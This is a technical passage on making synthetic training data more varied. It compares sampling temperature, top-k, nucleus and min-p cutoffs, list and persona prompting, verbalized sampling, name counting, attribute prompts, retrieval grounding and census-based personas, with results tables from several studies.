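After training, a developer can still change how a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, which is the same squaring as in the typicality example, but applied to single tokens.

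Other settings remove unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

Suppose a complaint begins "I am writing to complain about the" and the model has seven candidates for the next word. Six are sensible, if "Braille" leads to "Braille statements", and "of" is an error. The table shows each word's probability under different settings, in percent:

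| | Unchanged | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card | 50 | 75.2 | 31.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| fees | 25 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| app | 12 | 4.3 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| branch | 6 | 1.1 | 10.9 | cut | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| ramp | 4 | 0.5 | 8.9 | cut | cut | 4.1 |
| Braille | 2 | 0.1 | 6.3 | cut | cut | cut |
| of (error) | 1 | 0.03 | 4.5 | cut | cut | cut |

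Nucleus sampling stops at "branch" because the first four words add up to 93%. Min-p sets its threshold at 5% of the top word's probability. Here the top word is "card" at 50%, so the threshold is 2.5%, which keeps "ramp" and cuts "Braille". If "card" had a probability of 95%, min-p would cut everything below 4.75%, and if the top word had only 10%, it would keep words down to 0.5%.

A low temperature makes "Braille" about 17 times rarer, but a large enough dataset would still contain it. The three cutoffs remove it at this point in the complaint, however many complaints the developer generates. Blind customers could still appear in complaints that open differently, but only if every word leading to the mention passes the cutoff.

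Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, so their results reflect the effects of both training and sampling.

### Why a higher temperature does not undo the sharpening

If preference tuning squares a model's probabilities for whole texts, sampling at T = 2 does not restore the original probabilities, because the program applies the temperature one token at a time. Restoring them would require applying the temperature to whole texts, which would take the square root of each text's probability.

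When training raises the probability of every whole text to the power γ, the new probability of a first word w is proportional to

p(w)^γ · Σ p(rest | w)^γ

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the text after w. The sum is 1 if there is only one way to finish and gets smaller as the possible endings become more varied. The first word of a varied set of texts therefore loses probability because of what could follow it, and token-level temperature has no way to correct for that.

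Suppose the bank's stock letter about cards begins with one word and all ten access letters begin with another. The base model chose between those two words with equal probability. Squaring the probabilities of the whole letters changed the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of the stock letter's word, or 91% and 9%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of those odds, which gives 3.2 to 1, or 76% and 24%. Only an infinite temperature would restore the even split, and it would also make every other token in the vocabulary equally likely.

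Real post-training is harder to reverse than this, because differences in reward and fine-tuning on examples don't simply raise the model's probabilities to a power. Higher temperatures also produce more errors. In the table above, T = 2 raises "Braille" from 2% to 6.3%, but it also raises the error from 1% to 4.5%. If every word in a 200-word complaint had the same risk of error, about 13% of complaints would have no errors at T = 1, compared with only about one in 9,000 at T = 2.

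### Valid words mixed with errors

Cutoffs are meant to remove errors before a high temperature can make them more likely. That works only if the sensible words rank above the errors. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models and found that sensible words often ranked below errors.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested each candidate token by having the model continue from it, always taking the most likely next token, and then having another model judge whether the finished text was acceptable. At one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, they tried cutoffs as far down the ranking as the 80,000th token. The share of kept tokens that were acceptable fell sharply near the top of the ranking, but lower cutoffs kept adding acceptable continuations far below that. If "of" ranked above "Braille" in the bank example, no cutoff could remove "of"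 and keep "Braille".

Small losses at each step multiply over a text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the acceptable texts can still occur. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any rank-based cutoff, including one that adapts at every step. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better than smaller ones.

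They then estimated how much variety the cutoffs removed. They sampled the first two tokens of each text only from tokens that had passed the test, then sampled normally. Diversity measured by embeddings was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for nucleus sampling, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of outputs acceptable. The standard deviations are 0.12 to 0.15, so the ordering is less certain than it looks, but the test affected only two tokens per text.

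A model can rank valid answers above invalid ones and still distribute probability badly among the valid ones. Asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied this problem using tasks whose acceptable answers are all known, such as naming a random US state. For Llama 3.1 8B, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step made every state equally likely without admitting errors. The model had therefore ranked all the states above the errors, and the standard cutoff rules failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. The same method did not fully work for strings of random digits, so the ranking was also at fault in that task.

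Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat a uniform distribution as ideal, which suits random digits but not most datasets. Their results are therefore better evidence that rare texts are hard to reach than that any particular group is under-represented. They also do not establish which stage of training causes the problem.

They recommend that future sampling methods judge whether a token is acceptable by a separate signal instead of its rank. A developer making synthetic data can do something similar now by sampling with looser settings and then removing bad texts. In the example with 200-word complaints, that means discarding 87% of the output at T = 1. A filter that wrongly rejects unusual text as bad would also remove the rare cases again.

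## Asking one model for more variety: personas, lists and stated probabilities

A developer who cannot retrain a generator can still change the prompt. Asking for a list, or for an answer written in character, can bring out rare cases that the model seldom writes by default. But these prompts add no new facts or documents, so they can't supply anything the model's training text lacked.

### Repeating one prompt

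A model given the same prompt x many times draws each text y independently from the same distribution, π(y | x), so more draws make the dataset larger without changing any category's expected share.

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) showed in *BARE* how much a tuned model can leave out this way. They had Llama 3.1 70B write 500 messages in the style of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 online discussion groups, and let the model choose the group for each message. The instruction-tuned version covered 14 of the 20 groups, while the base version covered 19 and missed only a group about religion.

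Chance cannot explain six missing groups. If each group accounts for a twentieth of real messages, the probability that none of 500 real messages would fall in a particular group is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion. The tuned model also ran at a higher temperature (1.0, compared with 0.7), which should have made its output more varied. These are 2024 models, so the exact counts may not hold for current ones, but Karouzos and colleagues later measured a similar gap between base and tuned versions of OLMo 3.

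### Examples and personas

Worked examples in the prompt make a model more likely to produce text that resembles them. This helps with format, but the model may copy the examples too closely. When Zhu, Asawa and colleagues gave the base version of Llama three sample coding questions, it repeated phrases from them, and its questions were more alike than the tuned version's (an average cosine similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389). Choosing different examples for each request avoids relying on the same three, but it requires more real examples.

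Persona prompting asks the model to write as a particular character. Over many requests, the dataset becomes a mixture:

π(y) = Σ P(c) · π(y | x, c)

where P(c) is the share of requests that use character c. The mixture is more varied than a single prompt's output only if the answers differ from one character to the next. If the model invents the characters, their shares can be wrong too, as with the personas of which GPT-4o made 29% non-binary.

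Zhu, Asawa and colleagues compared these strategies on school math problems, using GPT-4o because Llama often went off track with the more complex prompts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between problems, where lower means more varied:

| Strategy | Similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt repeated | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, different examples each time | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, "different from the previous ones" | 0.398 |
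| GPT-4o, several problems in one reply | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 0.308 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base, one prompt repeated | 0.313 |

Personas gave the lowest similarity, but mostly by changing incidental details. A nurse counting bandages and a baker counting loaves can be doing the same subtraction, and a student model learns little from seeing it twice. Changing the examples made the math problems slightly more alike but the emails more varied, with a similarity of 0.511 versus 0.574 for a repeated prompt. Emails written together in one reply had a similarity of 0.363, close to the base model's 0.350. The base model is from a different family, so part of its advantage over GPT-4o may be unrelated to tuning.

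A model can also reason in different languages before answering. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that combining samples reasoned in several languages increased variety and covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values.

### Drafting with a base model

Because prompting had not reliably closed the gap, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues used a base model to write the first drafts. Base models follow instructions poorly and make more mistakes, so their method, BARE (Base-Refine), has a tuned model correct the drafts. The base model writes from a prompt with three examples. The tuned model then revises each draft separately, with instructions to keep its idea and make it more realistic and correct. In one case, the base model wrote an ambiguous math problem with a wrong answer, and the tuned model clarified the question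 and corrected the reasoning.

To test the method, they generated 1,000 math problems in each of several ways, trained Llama 3.2 1B on each set, and measured its accuracy on 500 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school math problems:

| Drafts from | Revised by | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training on synthetic data | | 21.8% |
| Tuned Llama 70B | | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | | 22.4% |
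| Base Llama 70B | | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama 70B | Tuned Llama 70B | 25.4% |
| Base Llama 70B | Tuned Llama 70B | 29.8% |
| Tuned model | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper also reports 32.8% for the combination of base and tuned Llama. Training on the tuned model's unrevised problems made the student worse than no training.

With Llama, revision raised accuracy more than drafting with the base model did. Revision added 7.6 points to the tuned drafts and 7.4 to the base drafts, while switching from tuned to base drafts added 4.6 points without revision and 4.4 with it. The effect of the base model is less certain because the test had only 500 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, but it appeared in all three comparisons, including the one with GPT-4o as the reviser. The results were weaker on questions about Wikipedia articles,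 where the all-Llama 70B version of BARE did no better than the tuned model alone.

Revision hardly changed the average similarity between problems, which is encouraging. But the average can stay the same even if a rare category disappears, and nobody counted categories before and after revision. BARE also requires a base model, which companies with closed models seldom offer.

A quality test in the same paper shows how filtering with a model judge could remove rare cases. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues mixed one generated example with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to pick the lowest-quality one. Random guessing would miss the generated example 75% of the time. On some datasets GPT-4o missed the tuned model's examples even more often, probably because it picked unusual real examples instead.

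### Several items in one reply

When a model writes a list, each new item depends on the items before it, and models seldom repeat an item. If a list has k different items, each makes up only 1/k of it. In Huang and colleagues' travel test, Llama 3.3 70B chose Chicago O'Hare in at least 97% of single requests, but O'Hare's share could not exceed 5% in lists of 20 different airports. Even if every reply contained the same 20 airports, two random draws from the dataset would match only about 5% of the time.

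El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested lists as training data. They used GPT-4.1 nano to write software requirements (statements of what a program should do), asking for either one or 20 per request. They generated 500 for each label, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on real requirements. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

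| Task | One per request | Twenty per request |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirement or not | 0.325 | 0.763 |
| Quality requirement or not | 0.430 | 0.590 |
| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 |
| Functional requirement or not | 0.365 | 0.425 |

Average similarity between the texts fell by 22% to 28%, and a measure of repeated phrases by 25% to 28%. The data was still poor for some tasks. The classifier for functional requirements labeled only 41% of real examples correctly, while labeling every example "functional" would be right about 61% of the time. El-Hajjami and Salinesi also had a model rewrite the prompt over three rounds to make the texts as dissimilar as possible. This made the wording more varied, but its effect on the classifiers depended on the task.

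Longer lists reduce the quality of individual items. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, asking for one answer at a time, two at a time, or as many as the model could list. The table gives results for a model picked at random from 18 open ones:

| | One | Two | As many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
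| Distinct answers out of 50 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 27.8 |
| Average quality | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Diversity coverage | 9.9% | 13.2% | 18.1% |

Diversity coverage is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the total that 50 distinct, perfect answers would get. Lists did best on this measure despite their lower quality. But quality fell as each list went on, and on another set of questions the average answer in a list was about two-thirds shorter than a single answer. Lists are therefore better suited to names, topics and short records than to long documents. A developer who needs long documents can ask for a list of topics and then request one document on each.

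Coverage also depended on the model. The best single model reached 23.8%, and picking the best model for each question would have raised that to 33.0%.

Asking for a list only prevents repetition within one reply. If a dataset of 1,000 items is built from lists of 20, each item shares its list with 19 of the other 999, so about 98% of all pairs of items come from different replies. Each new request contains no information about earlier replies, so the model may well write much the same list again.

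### Asking for something different each time

A developer can carry that information over by including earlier outputs in the prompt and asking for something different. Each text then comes from π(y | x, h), where h is the history of earlier outputs. In the GPT-4o test, this lowered the similarity of math problems only from 0.427 to 0.398.

Including the history also takes more computation as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 texts of 200 tokens each and includes all the earlier texts in every prompt. The dataset has 200,000 tokens, but the model has to process about 100 million tokens of history to write it, and the last prompt is almost 200,000 tokens long. Listing only the topics or names used so far takes much less computation.

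Telling a model to be different also doesn't specify what should change. The model can comply by renaming the characters in the same story, or by switching to subjects that real people never write about.

### Asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who linked mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, propose verbalized sampling, in which the developer asks the model to give a numeric probability with each response. In a typical prompt, the developer asks for five responses and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. The developer can also ask only for responses with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10. Lowering the threshold makes the responses more varied.

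The argument for the method starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most typical reply. If a prompt asks for one joke about coffee, the model gives the most typical joke. If it asks for five jokes, the model gives the most typical list, which according to Zhang and colleagues treats related jokes as equally likely. If it asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gives the most typical description of a distribution, and that distribution may be close to the one the model learned in pre-training.

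In one test that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for US states with probabilities. The average of ten replies had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pre-training corpus. But real models are not fully collapsed, and the probabilities a model writes down may not match how often it would give each answer.

In creative writing, outputs from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from single requests, measured by embeddings. After preference tuning, verbalized sampling kept about two-thirds of a base model's diversity in poems, while single requests kept about a quarter. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The simplest version of the method sometimes reduced quality. It lowered the score for GPT-4.1's poems from 68.6 to 63.7 out of 100, but spreading the request over several turns of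 conversation raised the score to 69.6.

In human ratings, the benefit of adding probabilities to a list depended on the task. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with plain lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling (lists with stated probabilities), so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. For stories, the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the list alone made almost no difference.

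Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition math problems, and another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions. They trained three small Qwen models on each set and averaged the accuracy over three math benchmarks:

| How the generator wrote the problems | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on synthetic data | 32.8% |
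| One per request | 30.6% |
| One per turn of a conversation | 33.2% |
| Five per request | 34.3% |
| Five per request, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five at a time with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

As in the BARE experiment, training on problems requested one at a time made the students worse. Asking for five at a time recovered 3.7 points, and asking for probabilities as well added another 1.8. Verbalized sampling beat the plain list for all six pairs of generator and student, by 2.2 to 3.4 points with GPT-4.1 but by only 0.3 to 1.6 with Gemini. More varied problems can still be flawed. One of the paper's examples describes a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible.

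### Do the probabilities matter?

Liu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling was no better than asking for a full list. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, with the request in either the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The table shows diversity coverage after 50 answers to open-ended questions:

| | Full list | Full list with probabilities |
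|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's message | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities made little difference in three of the four comparisons and clearly hurt results in the fourth. For GPT-4o, moving the request from the system prompt to the user's message had a larger effect than adding probabilities.

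These results conflict less with Zhang and colleagues' findings than they seem to. Liu and colleagues asked for every answer the model could think of, while Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five. Writing a long list already forces a model beyond its most typical answers, so asking for probabilities may add less. Llama 3.1 8B is also small, and small models gained less in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Even in those tests, verbalized sampling did not always beat a plain list. For poems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's diversity from 22.2 to 28.2, but OpenAI's o3 did slightly better with the list (26.8, compared with 26.0).

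In *PRISM*, a paper on a training method that shares its name with the prompt collection mentioned earlier, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that verbalized sampling improved on single requests, raising both diversity and quality for two small models on two writing tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B's stories, diversity rose from 30.2 to 42.1 and quality from 36.1 to 42.3. But the test did not include a plain list for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stating probabilities and how much from writing several stories in one reply.

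There is therefore much stronger evidence for requesting several items at once rather than one than for asking the model to state probabilities. Adding probabilities takes little effort, so a developer can compare results with and without them on a small sample.

### Banned names and a running count

Character names are a good test of memory between requests because they are easy to count across a whole dataset. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with their 20 models and compared eight strategies by the collision probability of each model's character names. With an ordinary prompt, this probability averaged 7.3%.

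Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Collisions became more common in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was not statistically significant. When the models wrote a story with placeholders and then filled in the names, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models.

Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced collisions to 1.6%, but new names accounted for almost nine-tenths of the remaining collisions. Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but with it the model named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. Its collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

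The ban also led to more invented names. In English stories, the share of names found in US records fell from 52% to 20%, and in German stories the share found in Berlin's birth register fell from 43% to 9%. A developer who checked only for the banned names would have missed this.

A fifth strategy gave a reviewer model a database of the names used so far. The reviewer triggered a rewrite whenever a name had appeared more than three times for that model or in more than 1% of all stories. This reduced collisions to 1.0%, but some stories needed up to three revisions, and token use ranged from 470 to 16,885 per story.

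The remaining three strategies are versions of the researchers' own method, speculative naming. The model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, each with a stated probability. A program gives every name n a score:

s(n) = max(share in the model's earlier stories, share in the current run)

It then picks a set with a probability proportional to

p · exp(−λ · s)

where p is the set's stated probability, s is the total score of its names, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Finally, it inserts the names and updates the count.

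Suppose a story has one character, and the model proposes Elara with probability 0.8 and an unused name with probability 0.2. If Elara already accounts for 20% of characters and λ is 10, Elara's weight falls to 0.8 · e⁻² ≈ 0.11, so the program picks it only 35% of the time. If λ is 0, the program ignores the count and picks Elara 80% of the time. A strict version takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%, so it would reject Elara.

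| Strategy | Collision probability | Names found in US records (English stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52% |
| 20 banned names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer model | 1.0% | 38% |
| Five sets of names, no count | 0.8% | 43% |
| Five sets, mild penalty (λ = 10) | 0.5% | 44% |
| Five sets, strict rule | 0.4% | 44% |

Separating the names from the story and asking for five sets with probabilities cut collisions by 89%, from 7.3% to 0.8%, and the count then halved what was left. The study did not test five sets without probabilities, so it is unclear whether the probabilities or the list caused the first drop.

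The count matters because without it, the model has the same favorites in the thousandth request as in the first. When Qwen 3.5 9B proposed names without a count, Elara remained the most common through all 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. With the count, Elara soon disappeared and Kaelen became the most common name, but it stayed at 4% to 6% because each use made the next less likely. In all 19 models compared, the name that was most common without a count ended with a smaller share under the strict rule.

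A fixed ban can't adjust in this way because it covers only names that were common before the run began. Under the strict rule, the program ignores the current run until it has counted 50 names, so it can't adjust at first either. Collisions were more frequent in this early period (1.2%) than later (0.3%).

The figure of 0.4% overstates the improvement because Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne are counted as different names. Around 40% of the names from speculative naming included a surname, compared with 5% or less for the ordinary prompt. Counting first names only, the strict rule's collision probability was 1.0%, hardly better than the reviewer's 1.1%. A student model trained on these stories would still see Kaelen more often than the 0.4% suggests.

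The strict rule used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. It's also unclear whether readers notice the benefit. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict rule's names more natural in 6 of the 8 pairs with a clear preference, a result that could be due to chance.

The stories themselves changed little. With the mild penalty, their average similarity fell by only 0.013. Counting reduces repetition only in the feature being counted, so a developer who also wants varied plots would need a way to label and count them.

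### Fewer repeats and true proportions

Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule makes names repeat less often than they do in human fiction. Real populations contain repetition, so a method that penalizes every repeat will make common things too rare.

The bank's real complaints are 60% about cards, 30% about fees and 10% about access for disabled customers. A strong penalty on repeated subjects would push each subject's share toward a third. Card complaints would fall to just over half their true share, and access complaints would more than triple. The collision probability would drop from 0.46 to 0.33, and the resulting collision ratio of 0.72 would indicate too much diversity.

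Verbalized sampling has the same problem if the developer ignores the probabilities. Suppose the model returns one complaint on each subject, with stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the developer keeps all three, each subject gets an equal share of the data. Drawing one complaint from each reply according to the stated probabilities would give the correct shares, if those probabilities are accurate.

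The distributions that verbalized sampling produces are sometimes close to human ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, and compared the donations with those in real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one than single requests did, and GPT-4.1 with this method matched a small model trained on the real conversations.

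But their test with US states compared the model's probabilities with how often people write about each state, not how many people live there. Stated probabilities can also be zero for things that exist, as they were for 115 of the 300 airports in Huang and colleagues' test.

A running count could preserve true proportions if it penalized a category only after its share exceeded a target. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest doing this for names, using the rate at which human authors reuse them as the limit, but they have not tested it. For the bank, the targets would have to come from a sample of real complaints.

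## Adding variety from outside: attributes, taxonomies and real documents

A developer can also bring in variety from outside the model by choosing a topic, a kind of person or a real document for each request. The resulting dataset is a mixture:

p_syn(x) = Σ w(a) · q(x | a)

Here a is whatever the developer puts in the prompt, w(a) is the share of requests that use it, and q(x | a) is the distribution of texts the generator writes for it. A cell is the set of texts written for one value of a.

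The weights w can be wrong, and the texts inside a cell can be too alike. Suppose 60% of the bank's customer letters are about cards, 30% about fees and 10% about access, and each subject has 100 equally common kinds of letter. A generator that writes all 100 kinds but gives each subject a third of the requests has a collision ratio of 0.72. A generator with the right shares that writes only five kinds of letter per subject has a ratio of 20. The second generator would pass an audit that counted only subjects, and the first would fail it.

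If every text belongs to exactly one cell, the KL divergence from the target splits into the same two errors. With t(a) for a cell's true share and p(x | a) for the real texts in it,

KL(p‖p_syn) = KL(t‖w) + Σ t(a) · KL(p(·|a)‖q(·|a))

If no cell is empty, a developer can remove the first term without generating new examples by weighting each existing one by t(a)/w(a). Weighting cannot reduce the second term because it doesn't change the texts within each cell.

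### Random attributes

In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) compared a prompt that gave only the label with one that also specified randomly chosen attributes, a method they call AttrPrompt. They asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a news article, selected the best suggestions by hand, and had ChatGPT propose values for them. Each news topic had ten subtopics, six continents, five writing styles and two lengths, which makes 600 combinations. A program picked one at random for each request.

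With the simple prompt, 68.01% of the generated news articles were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. With random attributes, each continent got roughly a sixth of the articles. The simple prompt's figures are approximate, since the classifier that produced them agreed with human labels on only 82% of that prompt's articles, partly because many had no clear location.

But the real articles, from *The New York Times*, also leaned heavily toward North America, so weighting regions evenly replaced one error with another. If 60% of the newspaper's articles were set in North America, an even split would cut that share to 17%. The right weights also depend on the topic. Real articles about tennis were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while those generated with the simple prompt were set in Oceania more often.

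The evidence on variety within topics is clearer. The table compares datasets of equal size in four fields, with vocabulary in thousands of words and the accuracy of a student classifier on real texts:

| | Vocabulary: real | Simple prompt | Attributes | Accuracy: real | Simple prompt | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70.8 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Product reviews | 44.7 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 82.2% | 57.3% | 66.1% |
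| Reddit posts | 50.8 | 19.9 | 25.4 | 84.2% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| Technical questions | 52.3 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 67.6% | 42.9% | 49.0% |

Attributes barely increased the vocabulary of the news articles. Some of the remaining gap with real text may be due to length, since the datasets had equal numbers of texts and the attribute prompts asked for no more than 150 words. Attributes improved the average similarity between texts with the same label more, closing between 37% and 71% of the gap between the simple prompt and real text, depending on the field.

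Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changed the accuracy of students trained on the simple prompt's news data from 76.0% to 76.6%, while adding attributes at a temperature of 1 gave 81.3%. When Yu and colleagues fixed every attribute at the value that had worked best on its own, students did significantly worse than with random values, so the gain came from varying the attributes and not from a few good values.

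The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the weights were faithful. The test sets were designed to have about 50 examples per label, so a dataset with equal numbers per label had an advantage over the real training data, where the most common news topic had 357 times as many examples as the rarest. On the four rarest topics, students trained on data generated with attributes did better than students trained on real articles. This is a reason to choose even weights for a classifier of rare topics.

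### A taxonomy of sarcasm

In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) compared attributes of this kind with real examples for building a classifier of sarcastic tweets. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT wrote about a few topics and relied on obvious signals such as starting with "Oh" or "Wow".

They tried three remedies. Grounding put a real tweet in the prompt and asked for similar texts or a rewritten version. The taxonomy method had ChatGPT list ways of being sarcastic, such as irony or understatement, and then rewrite a real tweet in one of those ways. Filtering used a second classifier, trained to tell real tweets from generated ones, to discard grounded texts that looked generated. The table gives each student's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets) and the share of the training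 texts that a classifier took for real:

| Training data | Macro-F1 | Taken for real |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.48 | 4% |
| Grounding, similar texts | 0.55 | 13% |
| Grounding, rewritten texts | 0.55 | 15% |
| Grounding and taxonomy | 0.51 | 20% |
| Grounding and filtering | 0.26 | 56% |
| Real tweets | 0.60 | 95% |

Grounding closed more than half of the gap between the simple prompt and real tweets. Adding the taxonomy made the texts look more real but made the student perform worse. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect this happened because they sampled every kind of sarcasm equally often, while a few kinds probably account for most real sarcasm. They suggest weighting each kind by how common it is, but did not test this.

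Training on the filtered data gave a lower score than the 0.43 a classifier would get by labeling every tweet non-sarcastic. The texts that passed the filter were rated the most realistic, but only because the same kind of classifier did both the filtering and the scoring. These results come from one dataset, one generator and one small student model, so differences of a few hundredths are uncertain, but the filter's failure is too large to dismiss.

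### Retrieving a document and rewriting it

A topic or a style still leaves the generator to fill in names and details from memory. Divekar and Durrett's method, SynthesizRR, takes them from real documents. To generate product reviews, it starts with 50 real reviews for each of 23 product categories and proceeds in three steps:

1. A search model compares each real review with 15 million product listings and finds the most similar ones. The program keeps listings with a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.9, which removes both unrelated listings and possible duplicates of the review.
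2. The program pairs some of the real reviews with listings found for them. These pairs are worked examples of how to turn a listing into a review.
3. The generator, Llama 2 13B, receives one new listing, three worked examples and an instruction to write a review in the right category.

One listing described a right-angled laptop microphone with a flat frequency response. The generated review mentioned both features and added that the sound was distorted when the user moved around. Using about seven listings for each real review gives a dataset of 8,000.

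Every listing is a separate cell in the mixture, and the generator writes only one review for it, so it matters little if the generator would write the same review of a given product every time. The dataset's variety depends on whether the reviews of different products differ and on which products the search finds.

Divekar and Durrett counted the names in 8,000 reviews of each kind:

| | Real | Prompt with 32 examples | Retrieval |
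|---|---|---|---|
| Different organizations | 3,943 | 480 | 2,718 |
| Different people | 3,952 | 400 | 1,528 |
| All mentions of organizations | 7,233 | 775 | 3,991 |
| Entity recall | | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Much of the shortfall without retrieval arises because the generated reviews rarely name organizations. They mention one about once in every ten texts, compared with nearly once per text in real reviews. Retrieval raised the number of different organizations to 69% of the real figure, but the generated reviews still contained only 12% of the names in the real sample. Some mismatch is expected, since two real samples would not share all their names either, but the names in product listings also may not be the ones customers mention.

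Retrieval also produced more varied names than attributes did. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, entity entropy was 6.0 for AttrPrompt's data, 7.2 for SynthesizRR's and 6.6 for real news. AttrPrompt and SynthesizRR used different generators, which may explain part of the difference between them.

### Why the students gained less than the data did

The benefit to students depends on the comparison. These are average accuracies over six classification tasks:

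| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full real dataset | 89.4% |
| Only the real examples used as a starting point | 80.3% |
| Prompt without examples | 65.3% |
| Retrieval without worked examples | 77.3% |
| Prompt with 32 examples | 80.1% |
| Retrieval with three worked examples | 81.4% |

Retrieval added 12 points when neither prompt contained examples, but that comparison favors retrieval because it still used real examples as search queries. When both prompts contained examples, the gain was only 1.3 points. Training on only the 50 to 100 real examples per class came within 1.1 points of the best synthetic dataset. With Claude Instant as the generator instead of Llama 2, retrieval added 3.2 points over the prompt with examples, but the resulting student models were less accurate.

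Wrong labels may have limited the gain. A classifier trained on real reviews agreed with the intended product category for 88.1% of the reviews written from examples alone, but only 72.1% of those written from retrieved listings. The figure for real reviews was 84.8%, so the reviews written without retrieval were easier to classify than real ones. Student models trained on the retrieved set still scored higher on this task (72.4% compared with 68.6%), probably because that set included more of the difficult cases found in real reviews.

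The documents also have to suit the task. When Divekar and Durrett used randomly chosen articles for AG News instead of searching for relevant ones, entity entropy, which measures the variety of names, rose from 6.72 to 7.07, but student accuracy fell from 85.4% to 35.6%. A developer who compared the datasets only by entity entropy would have chosen the worse one. A random article about football is hard to turn into a business story, so many labels were probably wrong. Random articles didn't lower accuracy on a task on detecting political bias, presumably because a model can write a biased version of almost any political story.

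### Personas sampled from population statistics

Official statistics can supply the weights for datasets about people. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced a set of American personas based on census data and research on names and personality. The collection had grown to ten regional datasets by August 2026, according to Greco and colleagues.

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the personas are made. A program first draws scores for five personality traits and turns each into a short description. It then draws characteristics such as age, education, occupation, marital status and place from a probabilistic graphical model, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. For example, it might draw a person's age, then an education plausible for that age, then an occupation that fits both. Drawing each one independently could produce impossible combinations,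 such as a three-year-old surgeon. A language model writes the person's background, skills and hobbies only after these characteristics are drawn, and a second request turns everything into descriptions of how the person works, travels, eats and so on.

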